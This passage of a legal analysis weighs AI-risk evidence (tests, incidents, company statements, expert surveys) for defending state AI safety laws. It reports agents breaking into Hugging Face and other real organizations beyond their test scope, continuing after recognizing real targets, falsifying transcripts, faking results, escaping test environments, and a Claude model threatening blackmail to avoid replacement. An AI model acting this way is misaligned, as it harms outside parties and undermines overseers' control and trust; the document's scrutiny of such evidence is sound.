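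Wijk and colleagues describe the investigation's limits at length. They spent six days at OpenAI and covered little beyond July 7 to July 13. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they say any removal important to their conclusions was acknowledged. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. Because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts they checked contained small passages that the agents had falsified.

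An opposing lawyer would ask about all of this, but none of it casts much doubt on the central facts, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each confirmed the intrusion from their own records. The explanation of why the agents did it is more open to doubt.

The number of agents could also mislead a court. The seven hundred agents shared messages, copied one another's methods and came from a few related models, so they count as one event rather than a large sample when estimating how often such things happen.

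### Warning signs and the duty to report

The breach supports incident reporting more than it supports any estimate of catastrophe, because OpenAI had warnings beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes several that the company missed or did not act on. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorized message channel and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. It made repairs and resumed the tests two days later.

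SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline would have helped only if an early event had triggered it. A report triggered on May 26 would have been due by June 10, a month before the attack began, but one triggered on July 5 would not have been due until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

The law's definition poses a harder problem. SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one did not. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the falsified transcripts might qualify. But a developer could fairly argue that the statute may not cover the best example of why officials need reports, and a gap like that hurt California in *Brown*. A legislature drafting a new law can avoid the problem by counting serious unauthorized access as an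 incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

SB 53 fits the evidence better in another respect. It requires large developers to explain how they manage risks from models they use internally, and the public would never have seen the model mainly responsible for the breach.

A developer might also argue that existing law is enough. Massachusetts lost *McCullen* partly because it had not tried the laws it already had. Schneier on Security asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The state would have a decent answer, because the Act mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended.

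### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The earliest case dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

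The most serious case exposed login credentials and a database with several hundred rows of an organization's data. In another, software that Claude had written and published ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials it then used. In the third, a model broke into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considers its incident closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. Its prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. OpenAI concluded that its breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

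Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for much of what happened, but not all of it. In all four runs of the most serious case, the model recognized that the system was real and carried on. Whether the fault lay with the tests or the model may not matter much for a law about safety practices, because the public might also want to know about the practices of a company that misconfigures its tests and fails to notice for three months.

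Developers could cite the low rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and the fact that none came close to a catastrophe. This rate is not the chance of a future disaster, because it is specific to the models, the error and the kind of test involved. Developers could also point out that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

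Other incidents suggest a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These cases make it harder for a developer to dismiss the July breach as a freak event. However, the count is little guide to frequency without a total to compare it with, and faking a result is much less serious than breaking into a company. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the breach a major warning shot that might be the last one. There is good evidence that it was a major warning shot, but the claim that it might be the last is a prediction.

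### How these weaknesses compare with those in Brown

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with some of their safeguards off. Testers turn them off to learn what a model can do without filters. Both companies say the protections on their public products would have caught or blocked their models' actions in these incidents. The closest parallel in *Brown* is the video game industry's voluntary rating system, which left California only a small remaining problem to solve.

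That argument works fairly well for the biology trial, which concerns what a member of the public could get from a model. It works poorly for the break-ins because developers do run models internally with reduced safeguards, so the missing protections were part of the real-world conditions. The state can also point out that its law is partly about whether the safeguards exist and work.

Outdated evidence will be a bigger problem for a state defending an AI law than it was for California. The gap in the game industry's ratings took several years to narrow. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues received new models from OpenAI and Anthropic while it was still running, and the field had advanced again by the time the paper was published. This usually helps the state on capabilities, because an old test probably understates what current models can do, but it may help the developer on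 safeguards, because the developer can claim to have fixed the fault. A state should probably plan to repeat its key tests every few months while a lawsuit lasts.

The AI evidence is mostly better on causation than California's evidence in *Brown*. The network tests and the break-ins are direct observations, and the biology trial used random assignment with the kind of comparison group that the Court found missing in *Brown*. The AI evidence is weaker on the size of the harm. The Court in *Brown* dismissed effects that were real but tiny, and no AI test or incident so far has hurt anyone, so the state has to infer the risk of mass casualties. *Turner* allows that inference if each step is reasonable, but strict scrutiny probably does not.

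| Evidence | What it supports | Weakest point in court |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Some models can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without human help | No active defenders, and no measure of what the model adds to existing hacking tools |
| AISI's estimates of doubling times | Hacking ability is growing quickly | Only six long tasks, and no link from ability to damage |
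| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Mid-2025 models may have helped novices modestly with some steps | No significant effect on the main outcome |
| Zhang's computer-based biology study | LLMs greatly improve novices' accuracy on biology problems | Accuracy at a computer is a proxy for laboratory work |
| Rodriguez and colleagues' account of the trial transcripts | Newer models give better advice, so the trial may understate current uplift | Nobody has tested whether better advice changes the outcome |
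| The Hugging Face breach, from OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues | Agents can attack outsiders without instructions to do so, and a developer can miss the signs | One event, no injuries, and a doubtful fit with SB 53's reporting duty |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Similar failures happened at a second developer, and two of the victims did not notice | Six runs in 141,006, after a configuration error |

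## Expert reports, company statements and forecasts as evidence

To argue from tests and incidents that AI poses a risk of catastrophe, a state will have to rely partly on the judgment of scientists, forecasters and AI developers. They can explain what damage a model's capabilities might cause, which a test score alone cannot show.

Judges often hear opinion evidence, but they ask what supports it. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician's experts blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals at work. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony. It said a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert," meaning the expert's bare assertion. That rule governs testimony in court and doesn't limit whom legislators may hear, but a judge looking for substantial evidence in a legislative record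 will probably also ask what supports an expert's opinion.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the broadest official review of the evidence. Governments asked for the series at a summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The published list of those countries includes China but not the United States. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they do not recommend policies.

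A developer would struggle to dismiss the report as the work of alarmists. Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known skeptics of AI catastrophe, was a senior adviser, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. But the state could not claim that either man endorsed every conclusion, because under its disclaimer the report does not necessarily represent any contributor's views.

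The strength of the evidence varies by risk. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on cybersecurity as robust. In one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. It is still unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment holds novices back.

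Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, and that there is too little evidence to tell whether today's abilities will grow into that risk. This conclusion favors developers. A state could answer that the review covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it misses the Hugging Face breach. That answer is only partly convincing, because the review defines loss of control as a situation with "no clear path to regaining control," and the July breach ended within days.

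A state that quotes the international report's warnings should also quote the doubts expressed in it, because the developer's lawyers will. The judge noticed when Utah overstated the Surgeon General's advisory.

The doubts can even help defend a disclosure law. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. They also list incident reporting as a way to gather more evidence. A legislature could reasonably decide to collect information first and write binding standards later.

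The 2026 edition is of limited use in defending laws passed before it was published. California's legislators could have read the January 2025 edition and the state's own California Report on Frontier AI Policy before they passed SB 53, but the 2026 edition can only confirm what they already believed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said about their models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. On August 7, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model had reached that level. It repeated the classification in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

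A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI cites tests in which Astra combined several unknown browser flaws so that opening a single file let the model run commands on the computer. In the tests OpenAI cites, Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

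The change in wording between August and September matters in court because uncertainty counts against the state under strict scrutiny. "Cannot rule out" expresses only uncertainty, whereas the September statement is a judgment that the capability exists. But OpenAI did not estimate how many people an attack might hurt.

Anthropic's statements on chemical and biological weapons changed in a similar way during 2026. Its CB-1 level covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its June system card, Anthropic said it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly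 help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 in July, and its *Transparency Hub* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same way. In September, Anthropic wrote that it judges Claude Mythos 5.1 to *have* CB-1 capabilities.

A company can treat a model as dangerous purely as a precaution, so the September wording is much better evidence for a state. It also helps fill the gap left by the 2025 laboratory trial, which used older models and found no significant effect. But it is a company's conclusion from its own tests, which others can't easily repeat. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 reached CB-2, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test its reviewers knew of was from May.

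Both companies also say that their safeguards make these models safe enough to release. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters may catch some of the rest. A developer would fairly insist that the court consider the reassurance along with the admission, but a judge can give the reassurance less weight because the company has an obvious reason to offer it.

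### Whether these admissions are against the companies' interest

People seldom say things that damage them unless they believe them, and the federal rules of evidence include a hearsay exception based on this. The rules normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that someone offers to prove that what it asserts is true. The exception covers statements so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interest that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing they were true. It applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify.

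A state would not need that exception if OpenAI sued, because the rules let a party use an opponent's statements against that opponent. If xAI sued instead, OpenAI's classification of Astra would be hearsay. The state's experts could still rely on it if people in their field normally use such documents. Judges are also more flexible about evidence at the preliminary injunction stage.

It is harder to tell whether calling a model dangerous hurts the company. OpenAI's classification of Astra led the company to delay parts of the model's development and release, and to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. But security teams will pay for a model that can break into well-protected systems, so announcing the danger can also advertise the product.

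AI companies' calls for regulation raise a similar doubt. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it, and said the bill would formalize practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Such a rule costs little for a company that already complies and may cost its rivals more. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would protect it from competition. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) recommends skepticism toward anyone who assesses a technology while holding a financial or political stake in it.

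This objection is strong against a licensing system, which could keep new companies out of the market. It is weaker against SB 53, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish safety frameworks. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047, unless the leading companies favor only the rules that cost them little.

The objection that a speaker is self-interested is weaker still against specific technical claims that outsiders can check. During one test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and OpenAI said it was reporting them to V8's maintainers. The maintainers can confirm whether the flaws are real, whatever OpenAI's motives were. Justice Kennedy gave a similar answer in *Turner* when Justice O'Connor objected that the broadcasters had money at stake.

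A company's support for a law is better evidence about the law's burden than about the danger it addresses. If Anthropic challenged SB 53 as too burdensome, the state could quote its endorsement. But the endorsement might also help another challenger. If leading developers already followed the practices SB 53 requires, a court might ask why California had to require them, as the Supreme Court did about video game ratings in *Brown*.

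Statements by individual employees are less useful. The 2026 essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent and gave no date. These are personal opinions about different periods and conditions, and a judge following *Joiner* would want to know how each man arrived at his number.

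### Surveys that ask about catastrophe

Surveys collect such opinions more systematically. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from a standing panel in May and June 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which anonymous participants see one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of one of that survey's extinction questions, which 1,321 of the researchers answered.

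| Survey | Harm in the question | Period | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
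| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable social harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean 21.5%, if nobody adds new safeguards |
| AI Impacts | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

California would probably find the 62 percent figure the most useful in defending SB 53, because the law's threshold is also about 50 deaths. But the survey covers a wider range of events than the law does. The panel most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and it also considered military systems and transportation accidents. SB 53 covers only help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human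 oversight, and models that evade control. A fatal crash caused by a self-driving truck could therefore count in the survey but not under SB 53.

The study by Saeri and colleagues has the most alarming numbers. On average, its experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 85 percent, which few experts would accept. This calculation overstates what the panel believed because the categories overlap, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, but a lawyer cross-examining the state's witness would use it anyway.

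The two thresholds in the definition of catastrophe, a million deaths and $100 billion, are also unequal. Federal transportation officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $100 billion corresponds to fewer than 8,000 deaths. A panelist who gave a high estimate may have been imagining a financial loss. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Their 95 percent range for the 21.5 percent figure, 16.9 to 26.4, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and the true risk could lie far outside that range.

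The researchers also asked about a world with "pragmatic mitigations," and in that case only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 percent. This suggests the experts think safeguards help. But a duty to publish a safety framework differs from the safeguards the experts were asked to imagine, so the state would still need evidence connecting the two. A challenger might add that some of the researchers favor action. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quotes one who calls the findings a "call to arms" and another who says laws may become necessary.

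The AI Impacts survey shows the widest disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers to the survey's extinction question ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. A legislative finding that "AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 16 percent" would therefore misdescribe the typical answer.

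Only about 14 percent of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited took part in its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers and later a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, declined. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned different versions of the question, and that all three versions produced a median of 5 or 10 percent. That is a good response to the concern about wording, but it does not show whether people who worry about extinction were more likely to take part.

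A survey's result can depend heavily on who answers. When organizers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, the average answer before the event began was 50.5 percent. The audience had chosen to come, and it answered more than two years later, so the comparison is weak evidence about the true risk. But it shows why a court would want to know how a survey found its respondents.

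### The skeptics' case

The best-known skeptical argument is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that models improve much faster than people can put them to use, because companies and institutions adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think this delay gives society time to adapt. They consider catastrophe from a model with the wrong goals a speculative risk, and they think the best defenses against misuse, such as better computer security, usually lie outside the model.

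The slow-adoption argument does not fit the Hugging Face breach well, because OpenAI's agents attacked during a test, before any customer had adopted the unreleased model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security measures would have prevented the breach.

Surveys also offer the skeptics some support. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey. The response rate was 7.6 percent, and they analyzed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, while about 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because they think it hides uncertainty and assumes respondents have special knowledge of the future.

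A developer could cite that 3 percent figure to support its case, but the figure measures priorities. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. SB 53 also addresses malicious use and loss of control, either of which could kill more than 50 people without threatening human existence.

Forecasters often make more cautious predictions than AI companies do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A state that cites those warnings as evidence of danger can expect a developer challenging its law to call the forecasters as witnesses.

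Not all skeptics oppose regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself, including evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. A state could cite them in support of a duty to report incidents, even though they doubt the catastrophe the state wants to prevent.

### What disagreement among experts does to each side's case

Disagreement among experts hardly matters under rational basis review, because the state needs no evidence. Under *Turner*, a legislature may choose between experts if its own inference is reasonable. A state could therefore accept Bengio's warnings about biological weapons over Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts, if it relies on the experts' reasons and the tests that support them. A survey median is a poor substitute because a judge cannot tell from it whether the inference behind it was reasonable.

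Under strict scrutiny, the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so disagreement among experts endangers its law. California's law failed in *Brown* despite the professional associations' joint statement on media violence. The nearest equivalent for AI, a one-sentence statement from 2023, is weaker. It said, without citing any studies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Altman, Bengio and hundreds of others signed it.

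A state can reduce the disagreement among experts by making a narrower claim. Experts differ widely about the risk of human extinction but much less about whether current models can find and exploit software flaws. If the legislature names large cyberattacks as the harm, the state can use OpenAI's classification, AISI's tests and the international report together without defending any estimate of extinction risk. It would still have to prove that such an attack could cause damage on the scale the law describes.

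Under Zauderer review, this kind of disagreement can make a required disclosure "controversial," as it did for the glyphosate warning. Disagreement over the risk of extinction should matter much less for a requirement to publish test results or security procedures. But if the legislature justifies that requirement with a survey about extinction, the developer can point to the survey's answers, which range from 0 to 100 percent, as proof that the subject is controversial.

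## The findings in SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cite a survey of experts or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. SB 53's findings cite one report and unspecified hearing testimony, and those of SB 1047 and the amended RAISE Act cite no evidence. A state defending one of these laws would depend heavily on the rest of the legislative record, some of which supports a different law from the one that passed.

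### SB 1047's findings

SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to test the model, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

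The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed its final vote on August 29, 2024, opens with four findings:

1. California leads the world in AI innovation and research.
2. AI could bring wide benefits, including in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science.
3. Without proper human controls, future AI development "may also have the potential" to create new threats, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons.
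4. The state has an essential role in securing the benefits, avoiding the most severe risks, and giving academics and startups access to computing power.

The first two findings support none of the safety duties, and the fourth mainly supports CalCompute, a public computing cluster the bill would have started to plan. Only the third describes a danger. It partly supports the protocol, the testing and the release ban, because all three could keep a model from helping someone build a weapon.

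The third finding fits the shutdown requirement less well, because it is about people using AI to create threats, while a shutdown matters most when a model acts on its own. The bill's definition of critical harm included serious crimes committed by a model with limited human oversight, but the legislature did not say why it expected that to happen. It also gave no reason for the audits, the 72-hour deadline or the 10²⁶ threshold.

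A fifth finding, near the end of the bill, is much more specific. California's constitution requires findings when a law limits public access to government records, and SB 1047 would have exempted protocols and audit reports from public records requests. Legislators therefore wrote that the unredacted documents might contain proprietary information or details that could threaten public safety. No similar rule required findings to justify the provisions that would have compelled companies to speak.

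SB 1047's definitions would have helped the state more than its findings would. The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. California lost *Brown* partly because its law ignored other sources of the same harm, and this exclusion would have given the state a reason for regulating AI models but not textbooks or video sites. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain similar exclusions.

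Legislators had more information than the findings suggest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) is a staff analysis of an earlier version of the bill, prepared for an April 2024 hearing. But the findings do not mention that analysis or any testimony, so the state's lawyers would have had to show which parts of the record supported each duty.

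### Newsom's complaint about evidence

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of how their capabilities are developing. He also thought the bill regulated the wrong models, because it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, while smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

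Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He thought a California-only law might be justified if it were based on evidence and science.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied in a press release that some of the world's leading AI experts had crafted the bill. That is a weak answer to a complaint about evidence, because a judge following *Joiner* would ask what data those experts had relied on. Wiener's better point was that the companies building advanced AI acknowledged that its risks were real and growing quickly.

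A developer challenging SB 53 could quote Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to show that he had found the evidence inadequate a year earlier. The state would have a good reply, because Newsom then commissioned a report and signed SB 53 only after receiving it. His criticism of regulating models by size would be harder to answer, because SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its main duties for high-revenue companies.

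### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

When Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on June 17.

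The working group reviewed existing research and drew lessons from the history of other industries. It ran no new tests of AI models, so the report is closer to a review of the evidence than to the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for.

The group was cautious about catastrophic risk, placing hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence." SB 53's sponsors quoted this passage to legislators. This honest description would probably be enough to defend a law under *Turner*'s standard, but under strict scrutiny, a developer would emphasize the word "unclear."

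In the report, the working group is more confident about transparency. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was dangerous and hid this from the public. The group used that history to argue that outsiders need access to AI developers' internal findings about risk, since developers know the most about their own models. The comparison is a good reason to require disclosure, but it does not show that any AI developer has hidden a known danger.

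Long extracts from the report appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis of SB 53. The working group recommended that:

- developers disclose the risks of their models, what they do to reduce them, and how the two relate;
- developers have to report harmful incidents, while users may report them voluntarily;
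- whistleblower protections cover dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own policy but no law;
- policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines;
- lawmakers be able to update the thresholds for coverage, or replace them with different measures.

The group also emphasized independent evaluation of developers' safety practices. It advised against thresholds based on company size because a small developer can build an influential and risky model, and it gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

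The report did not endorse any bill, but it was the best evidence California had when it passed SB 53, because the state commissioned it from outside experts and received it before the vote.

### SB 53's sixteen findings

SB 53 drops SB 1047's shutdown, audit and release rules and relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and risk summaries, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

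The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) begins with sixteen findings about AI:

| Finding | Claim | Source named | Duty it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | California leads the world in AI | None | None directly |
| (b) | AI could bring large benefits | None | None directly |
| (c) | The working group recommended sound principles | The working group | All, in general terms |
| (d) | Targeted rules should balance benefits and material risks | None | The law's limited scope |
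| (e) | A transparent evidence environment helps policymakers protect consumers and recognize good safety practices | None | Publication |
| (f) | Companies study their own technology, and public trust would benefit from access to information about it | None | Publication of risk assessments |
| (g) | Transparency can advance accountability, competition and trust | None | Publication |
| (h) | Whistleblower protections and public information sharing increase transparency | None | Whistleblower rules and publication |
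| (i) | Incident reporting helps monitor AI after its release | None | Incident reporting |
| (j) | "There is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control | None | Safety frameworks and risk assessments |
| (k) | The law should track the frontier and warn the public without burdening smaller companies | None | Computing and revenue thresholds |
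| (l) | Major developers publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers report consistently and sufficiently | None | Mandatory frameworks and reports |
| (m) | Officials need timely reports of incidents and emerging risks | None | Incident reporting deadlines |
| (n) | Smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future | None | Yearly review of the definitions |
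| (o) | Advances in AI capabilities could pose potential catastrophic risk | The California Report and hearing testimony | All |
| (p) | The legislature intends more transparency, but safety also depends on developers' care | None | Publication, and the duty to follow the framework |

Findings (d), (e), (g), (h) and (i) closely follow the report's statements of principle, with two omissions. The report says greater transparency can help "given current information deficits," but finding (g) leaves those words out. They would have helped in court, because California lost *NIFLA* for lack of evidence that people needed the information. Finding (h) repeats the report's list of ways to increase transparency but omits third-party evaluations, which matches the final bill's removal of the outside audit requirement.

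The two findings about catastrophe, (j) and (o), are cautious. Legislators said only that people are concerned AI systems could cause mass casualties and that recent advances "could pose potential catastrophic risk." This wording makes it hard to accuse the legislature of exaggerating, but it would hurt the state under strict scrutiny, because a finding that people are concerned is weaker than a finding that the danger exists. Finding (o) also doesn't identify the witnesses or date the testimony, so a judge would have to search the record to learn what legislators had heard.

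Finding (l) matters most for the disclosure duties because it identifies a shortfall in voluntary reporting, but it does not name a developer that fell short or describe what that developer left out. The legislature could have cited examples from spring 2025, when Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after first releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. (Model cards and system cards are documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and testing.) A finding with two or three such examples would have been much harder to dismiss than a general statement that "not all developers" report enough.

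Findings (k) and (n) create a problem with the law's scope because legislators wanted to spare smaller companies but conceded that those companies' models may become dangerous. Under strict scrutiny, a developer could cite finding (n), Newsom's veto message and the working group's advice about company size to argue that California knowingly left part of the danger unregulated.

SB 53 provides for new evidence. Starting by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must review recent developments every year and recommend whether to change the law's definitions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state's emergency services office must also begin yearly reports on safety incidents. California's lawyers could use the reviews and reports, though only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations.

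### What the committee analyses add

The Assembly committee's analysis contains much of the specific evidence missing from the findings. Staff prepared it for a hearing on September 11, 2025, the day before the Assembly passed the bill, and supported it with more than 40 footnotes. The evidence is uneven, and some of it helps the law's challengers.

On biological weapons, the analysis describes an MIT exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to look for ways to start a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and explained how someone might make them. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine, so it doesn't measure the marginal risk that the working group told policymakers to focus on.

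On chemical weapons, the analysis cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery AI system to generate toxic molecules. It produced 40,000 candidates in six hours. The system was small and specialized, so SB 53 would not cover it. The experiment supports Newsom's warning about such models better than it supports a law limited to the largest ones.

The evidence on loss of control comes from tests. In one, Anthropic's Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Committee staff acknowledged that such behavior appeared in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the risk. The staff's account is better than anything in the findings, because a judge can see from it both what legislators knew and how uncertain it was.

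The analysis is less careful elsewhere. It states as fact that a frontier model can guide a user in making "a previously unknown pathogen with deadly capabilities." Even the laboratory trial of 2025 models came nowhere near showing this. It also says that chatbots make up half of all internet activity, but the article it cites is about bots, a much larger category that includes search engine crawlers and spam programs. A developer's lawyers would use mistakes like these to question the rest of the analysis.

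The discussion of propaganda is a larger risk for the state. The analysis warns that chatbots could spread misinformation and make people adopt "the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors." SB 53 does not address misinformation, but a developer could quote this passage to argue that legislators wanted to influence what AI models say. xAI used a phrase about bias this way in its suit over training data. The state could answer that the bill's text covers only catastrophic risk and that staff wrote the passage. The analysis discusses trade secrets and compliance costs but not free speech, so nobody seems to have checked for this problem.

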